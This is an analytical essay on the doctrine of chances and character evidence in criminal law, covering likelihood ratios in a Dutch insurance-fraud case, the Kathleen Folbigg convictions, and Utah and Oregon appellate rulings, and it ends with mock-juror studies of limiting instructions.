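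An expert from the Netherlands Forensic Institute compared two hypotheses. The first was that the couple had a normal risk of accidental collisions and that many of their collisions had a "systematic cause", which in effect meant they were not accidental. The second was that the couple had an extremely high risk of accidents and that all the collisions were accidental. She reported that the 56 collisions were more than a million times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second.

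Mackor and Prakken explain how the expert reached the figure. Using insurance data, she calculated that even extremely accident-prone drivers would have so many accidental collisions less than one time in a million. For the first hypothesis, she used 0.91, the probability that normal drivers would have no accidental collisions. That probability fits a couple who had 56 collisions only because the hypothesis already included exactly 56 deliberate ones, so the total is 56 if there were no accidental ones.

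Mackor and Prakken accept the arithmetic but call the presentation highly misleading, because the report didn't mention this assumption. Building the number of collisions into the hypothesis makes the likelihood ratio much larger, but it also makes the prior odds much smaller, because very few normal drivers would deliberately cause 56 collisions in 74 months. The expert warned the judges to combine her ratio with the prior odds, but didn't tell them that her choice of hypothesis had reduced those odds.

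Suppose, for illustration, that a couple who stage collisions are equally likely to stage any number from 1 to 100. The probability that they stage exactly 56 is then one in a hundred, so evidence of 56 collisions favours staging over the expert's innocent hypothesis by about 10,000 to 1, not a million to 1. If the prior odds of staging were 1 to 1,000, the evidence would raise them to 10 to 1. With the reported ratio of a million, they would rise to 1,000 to 1. A judge who needs odds of 19 to 1 to convict would acquit on the correct figure and convict on the mistaken one.

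A second problem was that the innocent hypothesis covered only couples who were extraordinarily prone to accidents. The couple might instead have been normal drivers who had extraordinarily bad luck, or drivers somewhat worse than average. These possibilities fit the evidence to different degrees, and some may have been much more probable to begin with. Since the two hypotheses left them out, the judges couldn't have calculated the probability of guilt from the ratio, even if they had known the prior odds. Mackor and Prakken think experts should preferably not report on pairs of hypotheses like this.

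The trial court convicted the couple, relying partly on the expert's report and partly on a study that the Dutch Association of Insurers had made for another case, about a driver with 15 collisions in nine years. The study had concluded that the chance of so many coincidental collisions was negligible and that they "must therefore be due to other causes than coincidence". This inference confuses the probability of the collisions if they were accidental with the probability that they were accidental. The judges who relied on it were professionals, since Dutch courts have no juries. An appeal court upheld the conviction, and Mackor and Prakken found no sign of the same mistake in its judgment. The couple then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which had not yet ruled when Mackor and Prakken wrote.

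They would rather have experts use two hypotheses that both include all 56 collisions, so that judges have to ask which is rarer, a couple who stage that many collisions or a couple who have that many by accident. They hypothesize that this would mislead judges less often, but report no experiment on it.

The couple may well still be guilty. Witnesses described the same method in all the collisions and said that it looked intentional. Stichting VbV's *Stel betrokken bij 80 aanrijdingen int bijna 2 ton verzekeringsgeld*, a Dutch news item about what appears to be the same case, reports that the couple had eighty collisions and collected almost €200,000, and that the other driver had to pay every time. Bad drivers would surely have been to blame for some of their collisions, so the fact that the other driver always had to pay may be better evidence of fraud than the number of collisions.

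The prosecutors in this case also had an easier task than those in Smith's. As in *Castaneda*, the dispute was about a whole series, so the judges didn't have to single out one collision. If the couple had been on trial for only one collision, the judges would have needed something to connect it with the rest.

Both of the expert's hypotheses connected the collisions through the couple. On the first, they had a continuing practice of fraud. On the second, which was the defence's own account, they were persistently and exceptionally bad drivers. Either would make one collision informative about the next, and both enter the calculation in the same way, although most people would call only the first a defect of character.

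## Whether the link between incidents is character

In the Dutch couple's case, whether persistent fraud and persistently bad driving are both "character" depends on what the word means, and lawyers use it loosely. Simon-Kerr (2023), in *A New Baseline for Character Evidence*, treats "character evidence" and "propensity evidence" as two names for what the American rules exclude, and notes that the Federal Rules of Evidence have never defined character.

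### Two meanings of character

Character can be read statistically, as any stable tendency a person has, or morally, as only the traits that people praise or blame, such as honesty or cruelty. A man's tendency to lose his keys is character in the statistical sense but not the moral one, since few people would think worse of him for it.

American law gives some support to each reading. Miller (2014), in *Propensity Character Evidence*, defines the forbidden use as proving a character trait to show a propensity, and then using the propensity to show an act. Taken literally, this definition doesn't cover a propensity that comes from something other than character. Courts have also held that skills, habits and mental illnesses are not character, although all of them help to predict what people do. But many judges and scholars use "propensity" as if the word alone showed that the reasoning depends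 on character.

Australian legislators chose the wider meaning. Section 97 of the uniform Evidence Acts applies to a person's tendency to act in a particular way "whether because of the person's character or otherwise", according to a 2002 ruling reproduced in the Inquiry into convictions of Kathleen Megan Folbigg's *Index of judgments*. Rule 404 has no equivalent wording.

In *The Content of Our Character*, law professor Teneille Brown proposes writing the moral reading into the American rule, so that courts would presume evidence inadmissible only if it reveals an immoral trait. Judges would no longer have to separate propensity uses from other uses. Brown calls that distinction "gossamer-thin" because she thinks jurors automatically infer traits from whatever they hear. Her proposal would not obviously help a prosecutor in Smith's case, because evidence that three of a man's wives drowned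 suggests a very immoral trait, whatever purpose the prosecutor gives for it.

The reasons for the ban on character evidence don't all favour the same reading. Jurors are tempted to punish a man for his past only if they disapprove of it, and the principle that courts should not judge people for who they are also seems to concern blame. But jurors can overestimate how well any tendency predicts conduct, blameworthy or not. Someone who supports the ban only to prevent that mistake has reason to prefer the statistical reading.

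### Five possible links

| Link between the incidents | Character on a moral reading? | Character on a statistical reading? | Rule 404(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generally bad disposition | Yes | Yes | Forbids it |
| A tendency to drown wives for money | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| A single plan or a continuing motive | No | Arguably, if it lasts | Permits it |
| Knowledge gained from an earlier event | No | No | Permits it |
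| A shared hazard | No | No | Doesn't apply |

A generally bad disposition is the clearest case of character, but it predicts the least, since very few ruthless men drown their wives. A tendency to drown wives for money predicts much more. If the ban on character evidence exempted such specific tendencies, on the ground that character usually means something that shows itself in many parts of life, it would apply mainly to evidence that proves little anyway. The exemption would also cover tendencies to sell cocaine or pick pockets, which are specific too.

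A plan differs from a character trait because it can be part of the crime on trial. If Smith decided before he met Bessie Mundy to marry and drown a series of women, her death was part of that plan. Jurors who condemn him for the plan are therefore condemning him for the crime charged. The distinction matters less on the statistical reading, because a lasting plan affects the probability calculation just as a trait does.

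A continuing motive is a weaker link than it looks. Suppose that all the murders in the earlier example are committed by the tenth of husbands who are short of money, rather than by one husband in a million, and that these men are all equally dangerous. If the wife of one of them drowns, the chance that he murdered her is about 33 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for husbands in general. It stays at 33 per cent if two more of his wives drown, because the jurors already knew that he was short of money and learn nothing else about him from the drownings. To put the chance any higher, they have to suppose that some men who need money are far more willing to kill for it than others, and that willingness is a blameworthy trait.

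Knowledge gained from one incident can only help explain later ones. After Mundy's death, Smith knew that a doctor and a coroner's jury would accept a drowning in the bath as a misadventure. This makes the deaths of Burnham and Lofty more suspicious, but the Crown tried him for Mundy's death, which happened before he had learned this.

The link is sometimes hard to identify. In *Phillips v The Queen*, the Australian case about six young women, the High Court's second reason for allowing the appeal was that, where consent was in dispute, one woman's refusal was irrelevant to whether another had consented. The lecturer in Hearsay replies that the man's conduct connected the women's accounts. If he forced one woman to have sex with him, that supports another's claim that he forced her in similar circumstances. The women's states of mind had no direct effect on one another, but each was evidence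 of what he did. This link is strong, and on either reading it is hard to describe without attributing a tendency to him.

These distinctions explain much of the disagreement between Rothstein and Imwinkelried. Rothstein's claim that the inference needs propensity is true on the statistical reading whenever the link is something lasting about the accused, except perhaps a plan. Imwinkelried seems to be using the moral reading when he claims that jurors need not ask what type of person the accused is. But even that reading doesn't make him right about the brides in the bath, because jurors who don't rely on a plan have to infer a readiness to kill wives, which is character on both readings.

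Reading "character" to mean only moral traits would help a prosecutor more in a case like *Woods*. If the personality defect that Judge Winter saw in Martha Woods was an illness, it was arguably not character, and the ban on character evidence would not apply. But it would be odd if the admissibility of evidence about seven children's deaths depended on whether the defendant was ill or cruel, since courts can seldom tell which from the evidence.

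### Habit and distinctive method

American law already allows some inferences from how a person usually behaves to how he behaved on one occasion. Rule 406 lets a party use evidence of a person's habit for this purpose, although Rule 404 forbids the same inference from character. The drafters' example of a habit was going down a particular stairway two stairs at a time.

Sullivan, who would keep prior odds out of verdicts about deliberate acts, tries to reconcile the two rules. The drafters noted that habitual acts may become semi-automatic, and he compares such acts to a random process with a low probability of deviation. He therefore sees no objection to using a prior probability for them, as one would for a machine that rarely fails.

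His explanation fits the moral reading, because people are seldom blamed for what they do without thinking. It also fits a simpler reading, that habits predict conduct well because they are very regular. Telling the two apart requires a habit that people disapprove of. According to the drafters' note, courts generally exclude evidence of habitual drinking offered to prove that a driver was drunk at the time of an accident. That suggests blame matters, though drinking is also less regular than the way someone climbs stairs.

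Courts also usually let prosecutors identify a criminal by a highly distinctive method of committing the crime. Suppose a burglar cuts a heart-shaped hole in a window, and the man on trial has cut such holes before. If he does this in half of his burglaries, and other burglars do it in one in 100,000, the hole is 50,000 times as probable if he was the burglar as if someone else was. That ratio depends on how often he repeats the shape. A burglar who invented a new shape for every burglary would be no more likely than anyone else to have cut a heart this time. The inference therefore relies on a personal tendency to commit crimes.

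Sullivan accepts that the law is discontinuous here and compares it with his own treatment of the rodeo. He would not hold a randomly chosen spectator liable if 999 of 1,000 had jumped the gate, but he would hold everyone liable if all 1,000 had. Similarly, ordinary repetition does not make evidence admissible under Rule 404(b), but very distinctive repetition does.

A distinctive method doesn't always reveal much about a person's tendencies. If only five people in the country can open a certain safe, proof that the accused opened it in an earlier theft shows that he is one of them. Jurors can use that knowledge to link him to a later theft even if they assume that all five are equally likely to steal. Anyone could cut the heart-shaped hole, so that link depends on the accused's tendency to cut one. Courts accept both kinds of evidence, so the American ban evidently doesn't exclude every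 inference from a personal tendency. Even if Rothstein's argument is correct, it therefore doesn't by itself make the doctrine of chances unlawful.

### A hazard in the house

A shared hazard links incidents without reference to the accused's character, but it points to his innocence. Suppose one household in 10,000 has such a hazard, perhaps a faulty water heater that makes people lose consciousness in the bath, and that it kills each wife with probability one in ten. As before, one husband in a million is a killer who drowns each wife with probability one half, and any other wife has a one in 100,000 chance of drowning by accident.

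When three of a man's wives have drowned, there are three main explanations:

- He is a killer and drowned all three. The probability of this is one in a million times one in eight, or one in 8 million.
- The heater killed all three. The probability is one in 10,000 times one in 1,000, or one in 10 million.
- The three deaths were unrelated accidents. The probability is one in a thousand million million.

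These figures give a 56 per cent chance that he murdered his wives, compared with 99.999 per cent without the hazard. The hazard reduces the likelihood ratio of the other two drownings from about 2 million to about 50.

| Wives drowned | Chance of murder with no hazard | With a hazard that kills one wife in ten | With a hazard that kills one wife in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
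| 2 | 99.96% | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 99.999% | 56% | 1% |

Even with the hazard, the chance that the drownings were unrelated accidents is still less than one in 200 million. A juror is right to reject coincidence, but murder and the water heater are almost equally likely explanations.

In this example, more drownings help the prosecution only because a killer is deadlier than the heater. A fourth drowning would raise the chance of murder to 86 per cent. If the heater were as deadly as a killer, each new death would be equally probable on either explanation, and the chance of murder would never rise above about 1 per cent.

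Looking for the hazard can be much more useful than counting deaths. Suppose an engineer inspects the heater and finds nothing wrong. If he would have found a fault 99 times in 100, the chance of murder rises to about 99 per cent. If he would have missed half of all faults, it rises only to about 71 per cent. If nobody yet knows that heaters can fail in this way, his report leaves the chance at 56 per cent. The jurors, who don't know about such failures either, may think it is 99.999 per cent.

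### The case of Kathleen Folbigg

Kathleen Folbigg's son Caleb died in 1989, aged 19 days. Patrick died in 1991 at eight months, Sarah in 1993 at ten months and Laura in 1999 at 18 months. Patrick had also collapsed at four months, which left him with epilepsy and brain damage. Folbigg found the child each time.

In November 2002, Justice Wood of the New South Wales Supreme Court had to decide whether one jury should hear about all five events. According to his ruling, published by the Inquiry into convictions of Kathleen Megan Folbigg, the Crown conceded that the medical evidence about any one event, taken alone, could not exclude a natural cause. But it argued that taking the events separately would be artificial, and gave the analogy of four people who die in different hospitals of a mysterious respiratory disease. A doctor who knows of only one death calls it pneumonia. Then an expert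 discovers that all four had visited the same shopping centre, where the air conditioning contained the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease.

Wood saw some force in this, but pointed out that in the analogy each victim was known to have been exposed to a possible cause. The analogy is a good argument for considering the deaths together. But a shared hazard links its victims, so the analogy supports looking for a common disease in the Folbigg family as much as suspecting the mother.

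The possibility of such a disease was prominent in Wood's ruling. He allowed experts to say that several unexplained deaths in one family were improbable "absent some common genetic disorder". The experts on both sides had found no inherited abnormality, and he listed the negative tests among the circumstances the jury could consider. He would not let the experts state odds, because jurors might misuse them. He said the Crown could have had "a very real difficulty" if it had relied on the medical evidence alone. But the Crown also had Folbigg's diaries, which it read as admitting responsibility for the deaths, and her husband's evidence about her temper.

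The Crown also offered the same history as tendency evidence, arguing that she tended to become stressed, lose control with each child and then asphyxiate the child. It accepted that jurors could use this argument only after they were sure she had caused at least one of the events. Wood admitted the evidence on both grounds, though he doubted that the tendency argument would add much.

This alleged tendency is hard to classify. It is plainly propensity on the statistical reading. On the moral reading, one could argue that it was not a defect of character at all, since the judge who sentenced Folbigg described her as "psychologically damaged and barely coping" (quoted in Cunliffe, *The wrongful convictions and exoneration of Kathleen Folbigg*).

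At Folbigg's trial, the Crown gave the court a list of ten similarities between the events. According to *Crown Coincidence Evidence* (2003), all the events happened suddenly and unexpectedly, at home, during a sleep period and in a bed, cot or bassinet. Folbigg was the only adult at home or awake, and said she had found each child during a normal check. The children were still warm, two of them had a heartbeat, and in four of the five events she didn't pick the child up.

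Kerry Breen, a retired physician, and Stephen Cordner, a forensic pathologist, argue in *Kathleen Folbigg's wrongful convictions* (Pearls and Irritations) that these similarities were equally likely whether the deaths were natural or not. Their argument is convincing for most of the list. Babies who die suddenly of natural causes often die in their cots, and the parent who looks after them usually finds them. Such facts have a likelihood ratio close to 1, even when ten of them are taken together. Wood had accepted a similar objection only to a limited extent. He thought that the timing of the discoveries, and Folbigg's account of noticing in the dark that a child had stopped breathing, didn't fit what one would expect of a parent.

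In May 2003 the jury found Folbigg guilty of murdering Patrick, Sarah and Laura, of the manslaughter of Caleb and of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Patrick. The judge sentenced her to 40 years in prison, which an appeal court reduced to 30, according to the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Kathleen Folbigg Chronology of Events* (2023). The appeal court said in 2005 that unidentified natural causes were possible only as a debating point. It relied on the diaries, Folbigg's temper and the "striking similarities" of the deaths.

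During a first inquiry, led by the retired judge Reginald Blanch, scientists sequenced the children's genomes and found that Sarah and Laura shared a previously unknown variant of the CALM2 gene. In 2019 Blanch accepted that, on the genetic evidence alone, a heart condition might have killed the girls. But he thought the rest of the evidence, including the tendency and coincidence evidence, left smothering as the only reasonable conclusion.

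This reasoning seems to give the coincidence the same weight it had before the genetic evidence. Four deaths without murder had looked so improbable partly because nobody had found an inherited cause. Evidence of such a cause made two of the deaths less improbable, so Blanch should have reduced the weight of the coincidence before comparing it with the genetic evidence. He would be like a juror in the drowning example who hears that the heater may be faulty and answers that three drownings can't be an accident.

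In 2021 a group of scientists published laboratory tests indicating that the variant could disturb the heart's rhythm and cause sudden death. Thomas Bathurst, a former chief justice of New South Wales, then led a second inquiry. He found an identifiable natural cause for the deaths of Patrick, Sarah and Laura, and thought a neurogenetic disorder was more likely than suffocation to explain Patrick's collapse. Once one accepts this, he wrote, "any probative force of the coincidence and tendency evidence is substantially diminished".

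Bathurst also considered how improbable the Crown's explanation was. In a passage that Cunliffe quotes, he said it would be a remarkable coincidence if a mother had smothered four children over ten years without leaving a trace, and two of them also happened to carry a rare and potentially lethal variant. He criticised the assumption behind "Meadow's law", a saying associated with the British paediatrician Roy Meadow, that three unexplained infant deaths in a family are murder until proved otherwise. The Crown had not relied on Meadow's law directly, but Bathurst found that one Crown expert had adopted it explicitly and another implicitly.

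Folbigg received a pardon in June 2023, and the Court of Criminal Appeal quashed her convictions on 14 December (Neilson, 2023, *Decision made on Kathleen Folbigg’s conviction*). The court did so mainly because the new scientific evidence had substantially weakened the coincidence and tendency evidence. It also agreed with Bathurst that the diaries, read in full and alongside psychiatric evidence, were not reliable admissions.

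The court added that the 2003 verdicts had been reasonably open on the evidence then available. Breen and Cordner disagree, pointing out in Pearls and Irritations that pathologists already knew about the inflammation in Laura's heart and about Patrick's brain disorder. Some experts had told Wood before the trial that these conditions might have caused the deaths. The new genetic evidence therefore explains only part of what went wrong. The similarities between the deaths also made it easy to discount possible causes that differed from child to child.

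This case differs from the water heater example because the children did not all die of one hidden cause. Only Sarah and Laura shared the CALM2 variant, and Bathurst identified no cause for Caleb's death. The manslaughter conviction for his death was still overturned. The prosecution's case had depended heavily on the deaths of his brother and sisters, and once those had probable natural explanations, his was a single unexplained death of a 19-day-old baby.

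## What courts have done with the distinction, and whether jurors can follow it

The Utah Supreme Court adopted the doctrine of chances in 2012 and abandoned it in 2023. The Oregon Supreme Court narrowed it twice in 2021. In each case, the judges had to decide whether jurors could learn something from a coincidence without drawing a conclusion about the accused's character. The Utah cases discussed here involved repeated accusations, which raise problems that repeated accidents don't.

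### Utah's four tests

Prosecutors charged James Verde with groping a twelve-year-old boy in the summer of 2003. Verde denied it and called witnesses who attacked the boy's honesty. The trial judge let two men testify that Verde had groped them when they were eighteen, ruling that their testimony helped prove his intent.

Lee (2012) rejected that ground for a unanimous court in *State v. Verde*. Verde had offered to concede that if the jury found he had touched the boy, he had done so for sexual gratification. The prosecutors refused and could give no good reason. Lee concluded that they really wanted to show the jury what sort of man Verde was. He also rejected their claim that the incidents formed a plan, because nothing suggested that Verde had decided on all of them in advance.

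The court ordered a new trial, but it left the prosecutors one more argument, that three people were unlikely to invent similar stories independently. Lee treated this as an application of the doctrine of chances and set four tests for it:

- Materiality: the parties must genuinely dispute the point that the evidence is meant to prove.
- Similarity: the accounts must be alike enough "to dispel any realistic possibility of independent invention".
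- Independence: the accusers must not have colluded.
- Frequency: the defendant must have faced such accusations, or suffered such losses, more often than a typical person would by accident.

Lee described the conclusion in two ways. His chain of inferences ends as Imwinkelried's does, with one or some of the accusations being true. But when he explained the similarity test, he wrote that similar accounts make it more likely that the defendant committed "all such acts", a much stronger conclusion that the improbability of the series alone can't support.

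The doctrine soon spread beyond disputes about lying witnesses. Bulkeley (2017), in *State v. Lowther, 2017 UT 34*, reports that the court expressly refused to limit it to such disputes. Smoland (2013), in *Keep Calm and Argue the Facts*, a guide for Utah lawyers, called the doctrine "shadowy and oft-maligned" and suspected that it had confused lawyers and judges since about 1915.

### How accusations differ from accidents

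Everyone at Smith's trial agreed that three women had drowned; the dispute was about why. When three people accuse a man of assault, the dispute is often about whether the assaults happened, and the innocent explanation is that the accusers are lying or mistaken. One accusation can easily lead to another, which isn't usually true of drownings.

Suppose an innocent man has a one in 1,000 chance of being falsely accused by any particular acquaintance. The chance that two particular acquaintances will both accuse him falsely is one in a million if they act independently. Now suppose the second hears about the first accusation, which raises her chance of accusing him falsely to one in 50. The chance of two false accusations is then one in 50,000, twenty times as high. The two don't have to conspire, since a newspaper article or a detective's leading question could have the same effect.

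Similar details in accusers' accounts are a sign of truth only if the accounts are independent. Two liars who have never heard of each other will rarely invent the same unusual detail, but if one has read the other's account, we would expect them to share details even if both are lying. A judge therefore needs to settle first whether the accusers could have influenced one another.

Even independent accusations can support one another only if something links them, as in the shoplifting example. The link can also be innocent, because a lasting fact about a man, such as his wealth, fame or bad reputation, can attract false accusations.

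### *State v. Richins*

Ronald Richins's bad reputation may have helped produce the accusation against him. A fifteen-year-old girl on her way to school saw Richins, her neighbour, standing in his yard. She said it looked as if he might have been masturbating, but conceded that his hands might have been in his pockets. Her mother, who knew that he was a registered sex offender, had told her to stay away from him.

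In *State v. Richins*, the jury learned that four women had said Richins exposed himself to them between 2007 and 2013, and that two of these incidents had led to convictions. According to Pearce (2021), the prosecutor began by mentioning two coincidences, that he and the girl had the same surname and that the incident had happened on his birthday, and told jurors that these meant nothing. In closing, he asked them about the odds of "such a misfortune befalling Mr. Richins on five separate occasions".

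The trial judge instructed the jurors to use the earlier incidents only to decide whether the girl was mistaken or had made up her story, and not as proof of a character trait. During deliberations, one juror sent a note asking what to do if they couldn't agree. The jury eventually convicted the defendant.

The Supreme Court unanimously ordered a new trial. Pearce wrote that the gap between the permitted and forbidden inferences could be "thin to the point of being theoretical". He had "no confidence" that jurors who knew about the earlier incidents would avoid the forbidden one. But the court kept the doctrine because Richins had not asked it to do otherwise.

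The prosecutor's argument also had a flaw that the court didn't discuss. Richins had admitted one of the earlier incidents and pleaded guilty to another, and a jury had convicted him of a third. Only one of the earlier accusations was still in real doubt, so there was hardly any coincidence to explain. The incidents mainly showed that Richins had a habit of exposing himself to women.

The girl's account may not have been independent of that history either. If her mother's warning led her to see something indecent in an innocent posture, the earlier incidents could have caused the new accusation even if Richins had done nothing this time. His lawyers conceded at trial that her account was independent, and the court expressed no opinion on whether it was.

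Much of the opinion concerns frequency. The trial judge had thought that four accusations in seven years were clearly more than a typical person would face. Pearce held that a judge may not rely on intuition for this and needs evidence of how often such things happen. He used a version of the *Woods* case in which the accused runs an orphanage. Twenty-one children stop breathing properly over 25 years, which sounds alarming. But if she has looked after 3,000 children, and two per cent of all children have such attacks, one would expect 60. (The real Martha Woods looked after children at home.)

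That requirement is sensible, but it is hard to meet when the misfortune is a false accusation. A health agency can count children who stop breathing, but false accusations of public masturbation are hard to count because official records don't reliably separate them from true ones. If judges had enforced the requirement strictly, prosecutors could seldom have used the doctrine against a claim that the accuser was lying.

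Pearce also extended the independence test to causes other than collusion. A park ranger who said lightning had struck him seven times was more likely to be struck than an ordinary person, because he worked outdoors on a stormy mountain range. Similarly, a homeless man who lives in a dangerous area may often have to defend himself. Richins wanted the court to compare a defendant with others in his position. Pearce feared endless disputes about which group a defendant belonged to, so he preferred to compare the defendant with a typical person and then look for special reasons why the defendant might suffer the misfortune more often. But a judge needs some idea of how often people in a dangerous neighbourhood get into fights to tell how much living there explains, so the judge still has to choose a comparison group.

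### *State v. Green*

Others in Utah had already been trying to repair or remove the doctrine. In *State v. Murphy*, a concurring judge on the Utah Court of Appeals doubted that prosecutors should be able to use it to rebut a claim of fabrication. A draft amendment published by Utah Courts (2020) would instead have added versions of the similarity, independence and frequency tests to the state's Rule 404.

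The case that ended the doctrine concerned Torrey Green, who had played football for Utah State University. Six women said he had sexually assaulted them between 2013 and 2015. Green said all six were lying and suggested motives including money and attention. The trial judge let the jury consider all the women's testimony on each charge.

The accounts were strikingly similar. Most of the women said he had invited them to his apartment, often to watch a film, and assaulted them at their first private meeting. Most also said he told them they would enjoy it or were enjoying it.

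Green attributed the similarity of the accusations to news coverage. The *Salt Lake Tribune* began publishing articles about the allegations in July 2016, and five of the women went to the police only after at least one article had appeared. But all six had told someone about an assault before then. One had posted a poem about it on social media about ten days after it happened, nearly three years before the first article. Another had told her roommates and her mother in October 2014. The court considered these earlier statements mainly under the rule against hearsay, but because the articles can't have prompted them, they were also good evidence that the accusations had arisen independently.

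Both sides asked the court to drop the doctrine of chances. Green argued that it lacked adequate safeguards, and the state argued that the text of the rules dealt with the problem better. Durrant gave weight to their agreement and wrote that the court's attempts to clarify the doctrine had produced "more confusion than light" and that the doctrine's requirements had strayed from the wording of the rules. He did not hold that the doctrine was propensity reasoning, or that improbability could never count against a defendant.

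The court then upheld the use of the women's testimony and let Green's convictions stand. Durrant reasoned that the prosecutors had offered the testimony for a purpose unrelated to character, to show that the women hadn't made up their stories. He wrote that similar accusations from several women "corroborated each woman's story".

He didn't explain how the accounts corroborated one another without an inference about Green. They might do so because six independent lies of the same kind are improbable, which is the doctrine of chances argument even though the court had just stopped using that name for it. Or they might do so because a man who has raped one woman is more likely to have raped another. *Green* therefore removed the four tests without clearly removing the inference they were meant to control. In Utah, a prosecutor trying a man whose three wives had drowned could presumably still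 offer the other deaths to show lack of accident, and would no longer need data on how often wives drown.

In *Green* the court was also more hopeful about jury instructions than it had been in *Richins*, where it thought an instruction could not cure the prejudice. It accepted the trial judge's view that an instruction, together with the similarity of the accounts, had reduced the danger. The judge had thought a jury unlikely to find one woman's evidence weak and another's strong enough to sway it improperly. But similarity also makes the forbidden inference more tempting, as Richins's lawyers had argued, because a man who has done exactly this before seems especially likely to have done it again.

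Green's jury convicted him on eight counts and acquitted him on four, which suggests that it didn't convict automatically. But all four acquittals were on charges involving two women, and the jury convicted him on another count involving each of them. Because it found him guilty of at least one crime against every woman, its verdict doesn't show whether it would have believed each of them without the others' accusations.

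Colorado had made the doctrine of chances optional ten years earlier. In *People v. Jones*, a sexual assault case, Rice (2013) held that trial judges need not find that other acts satisfy the doctrine before admitting them. Prosecutors there can still argue from coincidence, but they can also rely on another reason, apart from character, why the acts are relevant.

### *State v. Skillicorn*

In Oregon, David Skillicorn drove his employer's truck into the back of his girlfriend's parked car after she declined to leave with him. As he drove away, he hit a neighbour's car too. He told the police that the truck had malfunctioned and jumped forward. The prosecutor called witnesses to describe his earlier driving, in order to prove that he had hit his girlfriend's car on purpose. After one quarrel with her, he had sped off, mounted the kerb and driven onto a grassy bank.

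In her closing argument, the prosecutor told the jury that when the defendant "gets angry, he acts out". She said that he had done the same thing before and that this proved his intent. The jury convicted him. On appeal, the state defended the evidence under the doctrine of chances.

In *State v. Skillicorn*, Duncan (2021) held that the prosecutor's argument was plain propensity reasoning. She had asked the jury to infer from Skillicorn's earlier behaviour how he behaves when he is angry, and from that how he had behaved on the night in question. She had not claimed that his vehicles malfunctioned unusually often. The court reversed the convictions.

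To reach that result, the court had to overrule part of its leading decision on the doctrine, *State v. Johns* (1986). Johns had shot his second wife and said that the gun went off as he tried to take it from her. The court had let prosecutors prove that he had deliberately assaulted his first wife six years earlier. Duncan pointed out that the case involved only one supposed accident, so there was no series of accidents to find improbable. The court in *Johns* had explained the doctrine correctly but then used it to admit ordinary character evidence. In *Jackson*, later in 2021, the Oregon Supreme Court said that it had made the same mistake in its other decisions that followed *Johns*, which means that it had misapplied the distinction for 35 years.

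*Skillicorn* also raised the question of whether the accused must claim that each incident was an accident. Duncan imagined a man who says he took someone's property by mistake, after two earlier thefts that were certainly deliberate. The chance that all three were mistakes is zero, but that has no bearing on whether the last one was. She concluded that it makes no sense to include events known to have been deliberate.

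That reasoning excludes acts proven to be deliberate, but it doesn't require the accused to call every incident an accident. If nobody knows why a man's first wife drowned, her death can belong to the series even if he has never said anything about it. In some sentences of the opinion, the court describes events as "claimed" to have an innocent cause, which helps explain Imwinkelried's worry that a guilty man could keep incidents out by not making the claim. On the narrower reading, his silence wouldn't keep them out.

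Duncan left open whether the doctrine, correctly applied, is itself propensity reasoning. Both sides had assumed that it wasn't.

### *State v. Jackson*

The court came much closer to answering that question ten months later. Prosecutors had charged Homer Jackson with murdering four young Black women in Portland between 1983 and 1993. All four had worked as prostitutes. DNA from Jackson, or consistent with his, was at each scene, but the strength of this evidence varied greatly. Fewer than one person in 10 billion would share the profile from a cigarette butt in one case, while about one man in 3,896 would fit the profile from a bite mark in another.

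The prosecutors expected Jackson to say that he often paid for sex, and that his DNA could have reached any of the women or places innocently. They wanted each jury to hear about all four scenes, arguing that his DNA could plausibly have reached one scene innocently but not all four. A criminologist testified that the chance of a prostitute being murdered in any 24-hour period was one in 160,000.

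That figure measures how rare the murders were, not how often an innocent client's DNA turns up where a murdered woman is found. The criminologist said that depends on how often the man pays for sex. A man who regularly visited women in the same part of Portland would have had many more chances to leave traces than other men, so his habit could link the four scenes even if he killed no one.

The Oregon Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that four innocent traces were very improbable. It agreed with the prosecutors that a jury could conclude, without thinking about Jackson's character, that chance didn't explain all four. But however many scenes one adds, the court said, the improbability of the whole series doesn't by itself make chance a less likely explanation at any particular scene. The example of the unlinked drownings gives the same result.

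The prosecutors argued that Jackson had probably been present at every murder and was therefore probably the killer. The Oregon Supreme Court asked what justified the move from the whole series to each murder. It decided that evidence from the other scenes would help to prove one murder only if jurors believed that Jackson had killed the other women. The prosecutors accepted that if he had confessed to killing three of the women, they could not have used the confession to argue that he had probably killed the fourth. Circumstantial evidence of the same three killings could not be used that way either.

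The majority therefore agreed with Imwinkelried that jurors can reject coincidence without judging character, but it also agreed with Rothstein that, at least in this case, they could not then convict the accused of a particular murder without judging his character. It left open that other cases might offer a way to take that second step without relying on character. Jackson's prosecutors had argued that the murders shared a distinctive method, but the trial judge rejected that argument and they didn't raise it on appeal.

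Justice Garrett, joined by Justice Balmer, agreed with the result but objected to the court's terminology. He thought the prosecutors' argument depended on the unstated premise that Jackson had an unusual tendency to be present when young Black prostitutes died violently. He wrote that this was a propensity, whether or not it was character. Citing Rothstein and the cases on distinctive methods, he argued that the rule forbids only reasoning from character. He would have liked the court to reconsider the point, but the prosecutors hadn't asked it to.

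*Jackson* and *Green* are hard to reconcile. In *Jackson*, Oregon's court examined every step between the other incidents and the charge, while Utah's court in *Green* was satisfied once the prosecutors had named a purpose other than character. A judge following the Oregon approach would have asked what linked the assaults that the six women described in *Green*, and might well have answered that it was Green's character. Under the Utah approach, the prosecutors in *Jackson* could have said they were rebutting a claim of coincidence.

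The Oregon decisions may also matter less in practice than their reasoning suggests, because a 1997 provision has largely replaced Oregon's ban in criminal cases, subject to constitutional limits. The provision didn't apply to Jackson, because the last murder was in 1993, and in *Skillicorn* the state chose not to rely on it.

### Experiments with jurors

Pearce doubted that jurors could keep the two inferences apart, and Durrant accepted that an instruction had helped, but neither cited an experiment. Psychologists have tested how mock jurors use evidence of other crimes, although the best-known studies don't test the doctrine of chances itself.

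Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks (1985), in *On the Inefficacy of Limiting Instructions*, studied a similar instruction. American judges often let jurors use a defendant's earlier convictions to decide whether he is a truthful witness, but not whether he is the sort of person who would commit the crime. Wissler and Saks gave 160 adults short descriptions of a criminal case, varied the defendant's record, and told the participants about this limit.

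| Earlier conviction | Mock jurors who convicted |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5% |
| A different crime | 52.5% |
| Perjury | 60% |
| The same crime | 75% |

A prior conviction for the same crime hurt the defendant most. If the mock jurors had followed the instruction, a perjury conviction should have hurt him most, since perjury bears most directly on honesty. His record also made no clear difference to how truthful they thought he was. They seem to have used it for the forbidden purpose and hardly at all for judging his honesty, which was the permitted use.

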